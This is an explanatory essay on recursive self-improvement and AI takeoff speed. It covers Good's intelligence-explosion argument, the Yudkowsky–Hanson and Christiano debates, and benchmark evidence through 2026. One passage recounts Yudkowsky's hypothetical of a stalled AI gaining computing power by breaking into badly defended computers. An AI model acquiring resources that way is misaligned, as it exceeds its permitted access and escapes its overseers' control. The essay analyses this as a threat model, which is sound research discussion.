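# Recursive self-improvement in AI: bottlenecks, takeoff speed and the passing of human level

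## What is recursive self-improvement?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. The idea dates from the 1960s. It has become a practical matter because the companies that make the most capable models now use them in their own research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI generates half of the new code at Google, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expects to have an automated AI researcher by 2028.

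Almost everyone agrees that AI can help with AI research, but people disagree about what follows, and much of the disagreement is about speed. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and takeoff speed refers to how long that period lasts. "Human level" means little until someone says which work it covers, because a model can match a skilled person at writing code and still be poor at deciding which experiment is worth running.

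### Good's argument

The classic statement of the idea comes from the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

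This passage is not a proof, although Gizmodo has called it a "simple and elegant proof". The argument needs each machine to design a better one, an assumption that Good left implicit, as Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Even with that assumption, an explosion does not follow, because the gains can shrink at each step. Suppose a machine scores 100 on some scale of ability and designs a successor that scores 110. If each later gain is half the one before, the next machines score 115, 117.5 and 118.75, and no machine ever reaches 120.

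Good also didn't specify how long each redesign would take. If each one takes a decade, people will have plenty of time to watch it happen. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quote the "unquestionably" sentence and object to it on similar grounds, because an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some part of the feedback loop becomes a bottleneck. So "unquestionably" is too strong, but Good did give a reason to ask how large the gains are from one machine to the next and how quickly they come.

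Good also assumed a very high starting point, an ultraintelligent machine that already beats everyone at everything. The process now under way began with systems that beat people at a few things and needed help with the rest. The loop can therefore start much earlier than Good supposed, but people then remain part of it and may slow it down.

### How the term came into use

Cunningham and colleagues could not establish who first wrote "recursive self-improvement", but they credit Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, with popularizing it in works of 2001 and 2008. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) described a "seed AI", a program designed to improve itself, and wrote of the "dynamics of recursive self-enhancement". The same work distinguishes a slow takeoff, in which AI takes months or years to surpass human ability, from a hard takeoff, in which it reaches superintelligence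 in weeks or hours. Yudkowsky thought a hard takeoff was more likely, and that it was also the right case to plan for, as an engineer designs a bridge for heavier traffic than anyone expects.

Yudkowsky sharpened the claim in a 2008 blog post, *Recursive Self-Improvement*. He argued that a process good at improving other processes, once applied to itself, should either flatline or "FOOM", a coined term for a sudden explosive rise. He thought an outcome between the two, with progress at a pace familiar from human affairs, was unlikely.

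Yudkowsky had in mind a program that understands and rewrites its own code. But today's models are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers that training adjusts, and a model cannot read those numbers the way a programmer reads a program. Instead, a model helps build its successor much as a human employee would, by writing code, preparing data and running tests. It is not obvious whether an argument about self-rewriting programs applies to this less direct process.

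Definitions of recursive self-improvement have changed along with the practice. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, requires a system to get better at improving itself, which excludes a program that only tunes itself. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reserve the term for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Ord includes everything from cases where people still do nearly all the work to cases where AI does all of it, whether the gains explode or fizzle out. This broad usage has the advantage of leaving open how fast improvement happens.

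### Four claims that often run together

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating evidence for a modest claim as evidence for a dramatic one. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers, separate four ideas.

In its most modest sense, recursive self-improvement means that AI helps with AI research, and the results are used to build later AI. Arguably, most technologies have a feedback loop like this. Engineers use computers to design computers, for example. AI has had one for years. Ord's examples include a 2016 project that used AI to find better methods for training neural networks, and a 2022 project in which AI designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices, the arithmetic that neural networks run on.

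A stronger claim is that AI could replace the researchers. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold at AI that, working on its own, makes improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at the same cost. People might still keep their jobs after that point because of regulation or slow adoption. Reaching the threshold would not guarantee faster progress either. A laboratory that replaced a thousand people with a thousand AI researchers of the same ability, speed and cost would advance at the same pace as before. For progress to speed up, the AI researchers would have to become more numerous, faster or better.

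Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips. Those inputs have been growing very fast. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that training compute, the computing power used to train a model, has grown by a factor of four to five a year since 2010, and that staff at the leading companies grew by a factor of two to three a year between 2023 and 2025. Rapid progress may therefore show only that the companies are spending more. A cleaner test is whether progress would still speed up if staff and chips were frozen at today's level, which depends on how strongly each gain in ability contributes to the next.

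The most extreme claim is that AI ability goes to infinity in finite time. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for this, although Good and most later writers use the phrase more loosely. The difference between this and mere acceleration is easiest to see with doublings:

- Suppose ability doubles in 12 months, then again in 6, then in 3, with each doubling taking half as long as the last. Infinitely many doublings then fit into 24 months.
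- Suppose instead that the doublings take 12 months, then 6, then 4, then 3 (12 divided by one, two, three, four and so on). Progress speeds up for ever here too, but these times add up without limit, so there is no date by which ability becomes infinite.

Ord is unsure whether anyone in the field believes a real system would reach infinity. A model that reaches infinity is more sensibly read as describing a period of very fast growth, which ends when a limit outside the model takes over. It would be a mistake to dismiss such models because infinity is impossible, or to take the dates they produce literally.

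### How a company makes a better model

The feedback loop runs through an ordinary industrial process, and the details of that process decide where it can speed up.

Researchers propose changes to the design of the network, the training method or the data, and choose the few that seem worth testing. They write the code and gather the data for small experiments, run them and compare the results. The winning ideas go into a large training run, in which the model learns by predicting an enormous body of text and other material piece by piece. The model is then trained further on examples of good answers and on tasks where it is rewarded for success. Staff then evaluate what the new model can do and whether it is safe to release. Once the model is working inside the company, it can help develop the next one.

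AI can help with every step, though not equally well. In an experiment that Chan and colleagues cite, AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), and in some cases they outperformed human experts. Coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct programs with little supervision, help to build the experiments. AI also generates training data and looks for patterns in results. There is less evidence that AI can help with large training runs, where engineers spread the work over many machines, watch for signs of failure and often have to improvise. Chan and colleagues expect that, as AI takes on more of the research, people may spend more of their time checking that the experiments are sound.

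Five inputs feed this process, and AI affects each of them differently.

| Input | What it does | What AI can change |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Choose ideas, write code, judge results | AI agents can take over part of the work |
| Experimental compute | Tests research ideas before the final training run | Better choices waste fewer experiments, but more ideas need more tests |
| Training compute | Runs the final training of a model | Better methods get more ability from the same chips |
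| Compute for running AI agents | Powers the AI systems that do research | More of it allows more agents, or longer work by each |
| Data | Supplies the examples and tasks from which a model learns | AI can write, filter and grade some of it |

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, while experiments took the other 90%. They found no public figures on spending for the compute that runs AI agents inside research teams. This gap matters because AI labour enters the loop through that compute. Adding AI agents to a research team takes chips, both to run the agents and to run the experiments they propose.

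### Measuring progress

Four measures come up constantly in arguments about takeoff. Two of them describe what goes into a model and two describe what comes out.

Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute is needed to reach a given level of ability, and it rises when researchers find better methods. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. Because of better algorithms, matching its accuracy at predicting text took about 700 times less compute in 2026 than in 2019, an improvement of roughly 2.5 times a year. Other estimates, which cover different parts of the training process, range from about 1.5 to 10 times a year, so there is reason to be cautious about any single figure.

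Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a company trains its next model with four times the computing power and methods that are three times as efficient, effective compute rises twelvefold. Multiplying the two assumes that a better method helps small and large training runs equally, but there is evidence that some methods help mainly at large scale.

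The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), built by the research group Epoch AI, measures the result by merging many benchmarks into one score. It estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models together, so that models which took different tests can be compared. Points on the scale are not percentages, and no particular score marks human level. Cunningham and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above its predecessor, Opus 4.7, and 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Their estimate of how the score rises with training compute implies about four and a half points per doubling. If better methods are treated as equivalent to more compute, the 16-point gap corresponds to roughly a twelvefold rise in effective compute.

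A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, produces the best-known estimates. When Chan and colleagues wrote their paper in early 2026, the most advanced model succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take expert programmers an hour and ten minutes, though that figure is now old. The model may need far less time than the human. The same model has a longer horizon at a 50% success rate than at 80%.

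Neither the ECI nor the time horizon directly measures how useful a model is to AI researchers. Chan and colleagues observe that current benchmarks mainly test software engineering and leave out much of the research process, such as coming up with ideas and deciding which to pursue. A model's scores on both measures could therefore rise quickly while it barely improved at the work that limits progress. Conversely, a model that scored only slightly higher than its predecessor could be much more useful if it no longer needed supervision.

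These distinctions leave three questions about the loop, and answering one does not settle the others. Does it accelerate, so that progress would keep speeding up even if staff and chips stopped growing? Does it run evenly, or does it surge and then stall when it reaches a part of the work that AI has not sped up? And does ability jump far above its earlier trend at human level, once AI can do all of AI research as well as skilled people can?

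## Could AI pass human level in a sudden jump?

Writers on takeoff call a jump far above the earlier trend a discontinuity, and usually measure it in years of normal progress. If a system gains in one month what the field would otherwise have gained in ten years, that is a ten-year discontinuity. A takeoff can also be fast without a discontinuity. If AI ability had been doubling every month for some time and kept doing so, it would far surpass human ability very quickly while staying on trend.

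The argument over whether AI will improve suddenly at around human level took its present form in late 2008, when Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated it on their shared blog. Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues later collected the posts in a book.

### The stall and the cascade

*Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008) compares collecting the interest on a bond with reinvesting it. If ability grows by a fixed amount each year, it follows a straight line, y = mt. If it grows in proportion to its current level, then dy/dt = my, and the curve is exponential. Yudkowsky argued that technology has so far grown roughly exponentially even though the human brains doing the research have hardly changed. If improving machines take over the research, it would be odd for the curve to keep the same shape. This reasoning underlies the "flatline or FOOM" claim in *Recursive Self-Improvement*, since progress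 would keep a familiar pace only if returns diminished at exactly the right rate.

The equation does not support that last step because m can take any value, as a commenter on *Hard Takeoff* pointed out. If m is 0.02 a year, ability doubles every 35 years, and if m is 2, it doubles about every four months. No particular value separates fast from slow. Yudkowsky answered a similar complaint by saying that the range of possible speeds is enormous and the human timescale is a tiny part of it, much as livable temperatures are a tiny part of the range in the universe. But people write the early versions of AI and build the chips, so the process starts at a human pace rather than a random one, and something would have to change that pace.

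Yudkowsky's post gives reasons why AI might pass human level in a sudden jump. Suppose an AI running on a thousand processors is improving itself so slowly that the changes it has already identified will take another fifty years. It appears to have stalled. It then gets far more computing power by renting computers or breaking into badly defended ones. Yudkowsky guessed that 10,000 times the computing power might make such a system only ten times faster at improving itself, but that would still cut the fifty years to five. Later improvements would also run on the extra computers, so each would be more likely to lead to another. Yudkowsky compared this to a pile of uranium, in which splitting atoms release neutrons that split more atoms. The reaction dies out if there is too little uranium, but sustains itself if there is enough.

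An AI whose self-improvement has stalled could start improving again through a cascade or an insight, as well as through extra computing power. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes a cascade, in which one improvement makes the next one possible. In human evolution, for example, our ancestors' ability to model other individuals may have improved their ability to model themselves, which led to further gains. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky expected insight to cause a sudden jump once an AI understood AI theory well enough to rewrite the standard textbook on it, because it could not take over the whole job of improving itself until then.

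Part of the argument rests on an overhang, meaning resources that already exist but that nobody yet knows how to use well. Neurons fire about 100 times a second, while processors in 2008 ran at two billion cycles a second. Yudkowsky suspected that computers could already support thinking much faster than ours if someone knew how to program them. Finding the missing idea would then let AI use years of accumulated hardware progress all at once. Recorded knowledge could also be an overhang, since a system that learned to read well could suddenly learn from a whole library.

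Much of this is out of date. Today's models have already read a large part of the internet, and companies build data centres specifically for AI instead of leaving the hardware idle. But a busy data centre can still contain an overhang. If someone finds a method that does the same work with a tenth of the compute, nine tenths of the machines immediately become spare capacity. The 2008 posts don't show that gains this large come all at once. Yudkowsky offered the gap between humans and chimpanzees as evidence, but called it "only a light suggestion" and declined to put numbers on the trajectory.

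### Bostrom's ratio

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the dispute into a more general form in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, sets out the formula:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard that is to do.

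Suppose a team supplies 100 units of effort a year and recalcitrance is 10, so the system gains 10 points a year. At 200 points, the system can do research too, and it adds 200 units of effort a year to the team's 100. If recalcitrance is still 10, the gain is now 30 points a year, and it keeps rising because each point adds more effort. But if the remaining problems are three times as hard, recalcitrance is 30 and the gain is still 10 points a year, even though the system now does two thirds of the work.

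A sudden jump requires optimisation power to rise sharply, recalcitrance to fall sharply, or both. Bostrom thought both were possible. He distinguished a slow takeoff lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one lasting months or years, and a fast one lasting minutes to days. In *Superintelligence 6*, one member of the reading group found the case for the faster end of this range weak. The commenter argued that overhangs in hardware and content had probably been used up already and were one-off events in any case. Continued growth in hardware would help any software project, so it gives no special reason to expect a jump in AI. The case for a sudden jump therefore rests mostly on growth in optimisation power, which is the feedback loop itself.

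The ratio is useful for keeping track of the quantities involved, but it cannot settle the argument because it holds almost by definition. Whatever progress occurs, one can calculate recalcitrance afterwards by dividing the effort by the progress. By 2013 Yudkowsky was framing the matter as a question about returns on investment, asking how much further ability a mind gains when it uses its present ability to improve itself. That question has an answer in principle, but finding it requires measurement.

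### Why a worse AI should come first

Hanson expected AI to arrive roughly as farming and industry did, and he doubted that one team's program would bring about the change alone. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later account on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a process in which many people improve many technologies and each invention gives others something to build on, as gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways. No single insight accounts for most of the value. Firms also copy one another, buy from one another and hire one another's staff, which makes it hard for one project to get far ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson still thinks the change could be very fast, because he sees history as a series of periods of exponential growth, each with a shorter doubling time than the last.

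Yudkowsky and Hanson came closest to asking the same question in the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion* (Yudkowsky, 2008). Yudkowsky granted that most AIs would not take off, and that a process feeding back into itself can stay stuck "for a billion years" if its output is flat or bounded. For instance, a compiler, a program that turns code into a form a machine can run, can make itself faster, but then the improvement stops. Hanson replied that this left open which AIs would be different.

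The evidence since then on where the gains come from favours Hanson. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) attribute the past decade's improvement in algorithmic efficiency largely to many small changes that add up, and much less to a few breakthroughs. A large single insight could still come later, but anyone who expects one has to explain why it would be unlike the thousands of insights before it.

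Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a more general argument in the essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) and summarized it in *Arguments about fast takeoff* (Christiano, 2018). He argued that a worse version of a technology is easier to build than a better one, and that a slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would have almost as large an effect. Someone would therefore probably build the worse version first, and the world would probably already be changing radically when the better one arrived. Investors would have a financial incentive to fund the earlier version. If an AI able to take over the world is worth a certain sum, then half that sum would have bought an AI able to transform the world six months earlier, and its owners would have had six months of extraordinary profits.

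By Christiano's test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. Even a slow takeoff would seem very fast to anyone living through it. The world economy now grows by about 3% a year, while a four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year and a one-year doubling requires 100%.

Christiano considers the difference between chimpanzees and humans the best argument for a sudden jump. If an AI slightly worse than its successor is like a chimpanzee, it will be of little use, and the successor will seem to appear suddenly. But he thinks the analogy is weak. Evolution never selected chimpanzees for the ability to do science, so they are unsurprisingly bad at it, whereas developers will try to make each early AI as useful as they can.

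Yudkowsky replied in 2021. He agreed that a worse version will exist first, but denied that its effects must be proportionate. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, and none of them was a slightly slower aeroplane. On chimpanzees, he argued that although evolution had not selected for engineering ability, a modest set of changes to an ape's brain made engineering, physics and much else possible together. AI developers may find similar changes. He also returned to the uranium example. If each neutron leads on average to 0.999 more, the reaction fades, and if it leads to 1.001, the reaction grows without limit, so a tiny change in the design makes a huge difference to the result.

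The reply about evolution is partly persuasive, because Christiano's argument explains why chimpanzees are useless but doesn't show that AI design has no similar steps. The uranium example is weaker than it looks. At a multiplication factor of 1.001, the reaction grows by 0.1% with each generation of neutrons and takes 693 generations to double. This hardly matters in a reactor, where generations pass very quickly. But if each one took six months, about as long as a company might need to develop and train a new model, doubling would take nearly 350 years. Crossing the threshold allows growth to continue, but how sudden that growth feels depends on how far past the threshold the process gets and how long each generation, or full round of the feedback loop, takes.

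Christiano's test has a problem of its own, since it measures the economy and not the AI. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI could improve steadily and still be too small a part of world output to show up until late. A simple case makes this clear. Assume that AI output simply adds to human output, and leave ordinary economic growth aside:

- If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling of the total begins when AI produces as much as people do. Over the previous four years AI has grown from almost nothing to that level, and total output has very nearly doubled. Ordinary growth supplies the rest, so the takeoff counts as slow.
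- If AI output grows tenfold every year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI produces only an eighth as much as people. Over the previous four years it has added about 12% to the total. The takeoff counts as fast.

AI grows at a constant rate in both cases, so a fast result on this test is poor evidence of a sudden jump.

The first of these cases comes from a comment on the post, evidently by Christiano. In it, he raised his probability of a fast takeoff, by this test, from 30% to 40–50%. But nearly all of that probability was for scenarios close to the boundary between fast and slow. His probability of the abrupt leap Yudkowsky has in mind had fallen below 10%. He also expected people and AI to produce more together than the simple sum of their separate output, which would slow takeoff. Another commenter thought this effect small enough to ignore.

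### How wide is human level?

Both sides often write as if human level were a line that an AI crosses on a particular day. Yudkowsky has argued that the distance between a village idiot and Einstein is very small on the scale of possible minds, and Bostrom later made the same argument. If so, an AI that improved at a steady rate would spend a long time below the human range and then pass through it in a very short time.

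Games offer a way to check this, because they have beginners, champions and decades of records. The research group AI Impacts found that chess programs took about half a century to go from beginner level to better than any person. Go programs took about three decades, so the range of human skill was wide in at least these two games.

Go also shows that AI can cover the last part of the range much faster than the rest. In 2012 the best programs played like strong amateurs, at about four or five dan on the amateur scale. Four years later DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. DeepMind estimated that an earlier version was already four or five stones (the unit of handicap in Go) stronger than the 2012 programs, and extra computing power during play accounts for only about one of those stones. This progress was quick, but the remaining distance was also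 short, since the best professionals are only a few stones stronger than strong amateurs.

These records are a limited guide to AI research, because only small groups worked on the programs for most of the period and no chess program helped to write its successor. They are good evidence that the gap between a weak and an excellent human can be large, but much poorer evidence of how many years AI will need to cross that gap in other fields.

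A more basic difficulty is that general ability covers many kinds of work, and an AI crosses the human range in each at a different time. Genewein and colleagues note that AI has already produced a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time, and has translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. But they also list clear practical weaknesses in today's models, including in learning continually from experience, handling very long tasks and planning robustly. They use "human-level" for a system that matches the median person at most intellectual tasks, and expect the first such system to be far better than people at many of them. By that definition, AI began crossing human level decades ago, one kind of task at a time, and is still doing so.

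AI's abilities are uneven, so it passes human level at different tasks over a period of years. This supports the gradual view but leaves room for a late surge. A research project might take a person 100 hours, of which AI can do 90 hours' worth in one. The project then takes 11 hours, because the person still needs ten for the rest. If AI learns to do that last part as quickly, the project takes about an hour and seven minutes, which is about ten times faster again. This is a more modest and more believable form of the argument about the missing insight, in which one weakness holds back a great deal of existing ability. But it requires the last few weaknesses to disappear together. If they disappear one at a time, there will be a series of smaller surges instead.

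### What copying changes

Unlike a skilled person, an AI that matches one can be copied. Genewein and colleagues argue that copying alone could take AI well past human level, even if individual systems never became any smarter.

One proposed standard for superhuman ability requires a system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem using 2010 technology, and to do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. No single copy of a human-level system comes near this standard. But its proponents see no good reason to deny the label "superhuman" to a collective of millions or billions of copies, each running far faster than a person.

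The report estimates how quickly such a collective could grow by multiplying three yearly growth factors: 1.5 for cheaper computing, 2.5 for investment in hardware and 3 for algorithmic efficiency. The product is 11.25, which it rounds down to 10. If each copy needs a fixed amount of effective compute, a company that can run a thousand copies today could run a million in three years. The report also cites an estimate by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that the AI population could grow by a factor of 25 a year, which would shorten this to a little over two years. These rates are extraordinary, but tenfold a year is about 21% a month, so people would see the increase in numbers coming.

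A real jump could come from machines that are already running. A company whose data centres are full of other work can switch them to running AI researchers as soon as those researchers become worth having. Genewein and colleagues estimate that increasing their number about twentyfold could take hours if the company reassigns its machines, or weeks if it has to install new ones, whereas training twenty times as many people takes years. This is another form of overhang, but it can happen even if all the hardware was already in use.

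Speed and memory also make a sudden jump more likely. Today's models can take in several books in seconds, and more or faster computers can speed up their reasoning. Copies also keep what the original has learned. If one AI spends a month becoming an expert in a narrow part of chip design, the company can have ten thousand such experts the next day, whereas a human expert's apprentices each start almost from the beginning. Copies of the same model can also pool what they learn by averaging the adjustments that training makes to each of them. However, a record of another's actions is not always enough to learn how to make good decisions.

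The best objection to all this comes from *Hard Takeoff*, where Yudkowsky argued that adding more brains is a poor substitute for a better brain. Four chimpanzees together can't do what one human can, and a thousand scientists who have read a field's papers between them are not equivalent to one scientist who has read them all. If he is right, a million copies of a competent researcher might produce a great deal of competent research without ever having the idea that a better mind would have had.

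Genewein and colleagues argue that human organisations need layers of managers because people communicate slowly, whereas an AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee. But they also note that human groups do well because they work in parallel and combine people with different skills. Copies of an AI can easily work in parallel. Whether nearly identical copies can also combine different skills is an open question, and the efficiency gains of today's AI teams often come from parallel work rather than specialisation.

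The effect of copying an AI should depend heavily on the task. Ten thousand copies can search ten thousand parts of a program for bugs at the same time. They help much less with a proof in which each step depends on the one before, or with an experiment that takes three weeks to run regardless of the number of copies.

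## Has AI progress so far been smooth?

Large jumps happen in technology, but they are uncommon even when people search for them. AI Impacts collected cases in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) to judge how likely a jump is in AI, and kept adding to them until 2020. It measured each jump as the number of years the progress would normally have taken, minus the years it actually took. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and was gaining two units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. That 200-unit gain would normally have taken 100 years but took five, so the invention counts as a 95-year discontinuity.

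AI Impacts examined 38 trends for jumps equal to at least ten years' progress, and called those of at least 100 years large. Fifteen trends contained a large jump. In some of these, the earlier data were too ragged to establish a trend, but 12 had a large jump that clearly broke with the past. Only ten events produced all of these clear cases. Because AI Impacts picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, 12 in 38 is more like an upper limit than a typical rate.

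The results also depend heavily on what one measures. Nuclear weapons brought roughly 7,000 years' worth of progress in the energy released per weight of explosive, but no clear progress in energy per dollar. Penicillin caused no jump of even ten years' worth of progress in reducing American deaths from syphilis. The results also depend on the curve one expects. The size of the Royal Navy's largest ships shows several jumps if one expects steady or exponential growth, but none of more than ten years if one expects hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage growth rate itself keeps rising.

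Two of the 38 trends concern AI, and neither contains a ten-year jump. One is the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other is the error rate in a yearly image-recognition contest. The neural network AlexNet won that contest in 2012 by a margin that helped to start the current AI boom, but only two years of earlier results were available for comparison.

Some inventions also make later progress faster, as seems to have happened recently in AI. In superconductor research, for example, the record temperature rose by about 0.4 kelvin a year until a new family of materials appeared in the 1980s, and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards.

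### The change of pace in 2024

In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI examined whether progress has been faster since then. It used four measures of ability: the ECI, METR's time horizon at a 50% success rate, an index based on mathematics tests, and another based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. For each measure, it fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data, from a straight line to a hyperbola, and checked how well each predicted the results of later models.

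Three of the four measures had sped up. The curve that predicted best across those three was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast. (For the time horizon, Epoch used a logarithmic scale, on which steady doubling is a straight line.)

Two straight lines suggest that progress sped up once, whereas a strengthening feedback loop should produce a curve that keeps bending upwards. The evidence isn't strong enough to rule out such a curve, because on any single measure several accelerating curves fit the data nearly as well as the two lines. The timing of the change is also uncertain. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated the change in the ECI to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out. Companies were changing several things around then, including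 how much computing power a model uses to answer a question and how much reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) it receives, and Epoch's data can't separate the effects of these changes.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. This may be because it gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, which is not what companies have been training for. Epoch also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes an acceleration harder to detect. The three measures that did show acceleration lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and so reward the model automatically. Progress may have sped up much less in work that is harder to grade.

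Estimates of how fast the time horizon is growing vary. METR originally found that it doubled every seven months, or grew a little more than threefold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, puts the doubling time for models released in 2024 and 2025 at about three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. Epoch's earlier analysis found that the growth rate had risen by only 40%. Commenters on the post said that the horizon at an 80% success rate seemed to have gained a one-off boost, then returned to its old growth rate after OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. The post itself gives a reason to expect a slowdown. Companies were expanding reinforcement learning from a small base, and they can't keep doing so at the same rate once it takes up a large part of their computing power.

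### The records of 2026

Epoch AI calculated that, as of September 2026, the best ECI score had been rising by 14 points a year among reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year among earlier models. The table compares some of the record-holders with the 14-point trend. Epoch fitted that trend to models up to Claude Fable 5, so the last row compares a new score with a forecast.

| Model | Released | ECI score | Trend at that date | Difference |
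|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 141.0 | +1.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.7 | +1.4 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 | 152.4 | −2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 | +1.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 | +0.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 167.9 | +6 |

The differences are small until the last row, and the scores are uncertain by about one and a half points either way for o1 and o3 and about three for GPT-5.5 Pro and Fable 5. Yet the pace from one record to the next has been quite uneven. The record rose by about three points in the six months from o3 to GPT-5 Pro, half the usual rate, and then by more than eleven in the next six and a half months. Before reasoning models, progress at the frontier could almost stop. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after March 2023,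 longer than any model since. The model that overtook it scored only a third of a point more.

The most disputed jump is that of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and gave only to selected organisations. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the model represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's own version of the index, which includes internal tests. Converted to Epoch's public scale, however, its score was about 161, which was roughly on trend. Todd thought even 161 was probably a little high because of a mistake in the scaling.

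Both readings can be right, because one compares Mythos Preview with Anthropic's previous best model and the other compares it with the industry trend. A commenter on Todd's post pointed out that both rest on the same Anthropic data. The previous best model, Opus 4.6, had scored 155 on the public index in February, about two points below the industry trend. Mythos Preview's 161 came two months later, a gain that would normally take about five months. But the industry trend had reached 159.5 by early April, so Mythos Preview was only a point or two above it.

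Even the jump within Anthropic is hard to measure. The company estimated its speed-up at 1.9 to 4.3 times, depending on which earlier model it took as the turning point. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of Anthropic's method, explains that Mythos Preview's score is less certain because most of the tests were too easy for it. The jump may also have been larger in some skills than in others. When Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, it found a major advance in building working attacks on software.

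Todd thought the most likely explanations were chance, including Anthropic catching up with its rivals, and an unusually large training run. He doubted that AI was yet helping Anthropic's researchers enough to account for the jump. He suggested watching whether the next one or two big releases were also above trend. GPT-5.5 Pro and Fable 5 were slightly above it, but no later model in Epoch's data broke the record before September. By late August, the record was two and a half points below the trend.

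Progress appeared to speed up in the autumn. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Fable 5.2 scored 174, above the trend from before OpenAI's Astra models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is roughly level with it. The record rose by more than eleven points from June to November, nearly twice the usual pace. Fable 5.2's score is about five months ahead of the trend and at the very top of the range in which Epoch expected nine out of ten results to fall. This is reasonable evidence of a faster pace, though two models released close together do not establish a new trend.

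It is far from a discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense. At 14 points a year, a ten-year jump would be 140 points. The whole rise from GPT-4 to Fable 5.2 is 48 points, and it took more than three and a half years.

Even the models at the top of the index fall short at ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave those two models and four others tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

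### Large inventions under a smooth curve

Some of the smoothness comes from combining many tests. On a single benchmark, scores tend to stay low, climb quickly and then level off near the top. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve like this to each test in the ECI. Because the tests differ in difficulty, some are always in the steep part of their curve while others are flat, so the index can rise steadily. Todd counts 37 benchmarks in the index, so a new method that greatly improves scores on only two of them will hardly move it.

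A smooth curve can also be the product of only a few ideas. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made language models 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where that gain came from. They took a small modern model, undid its improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to perform as well. Most improvements raised efficiency by less than a factor of two. Their effects also overlapped, so the modern model was only 7.9 times as efficient as the older design, rather than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Even with other researchers' estimates for improvements the team did not test, such as better data, the total gain was less than a factor of 100.

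The team found the missing gains when it compared models of different sizes. The older design, the LSTM, reads text one piece at a time. The Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 and today's language models use, processes a whole passage in parallel. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the size of the training run. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues estimated, by extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023, that switching to an early kind of Transformer gave a 352-fold gain.

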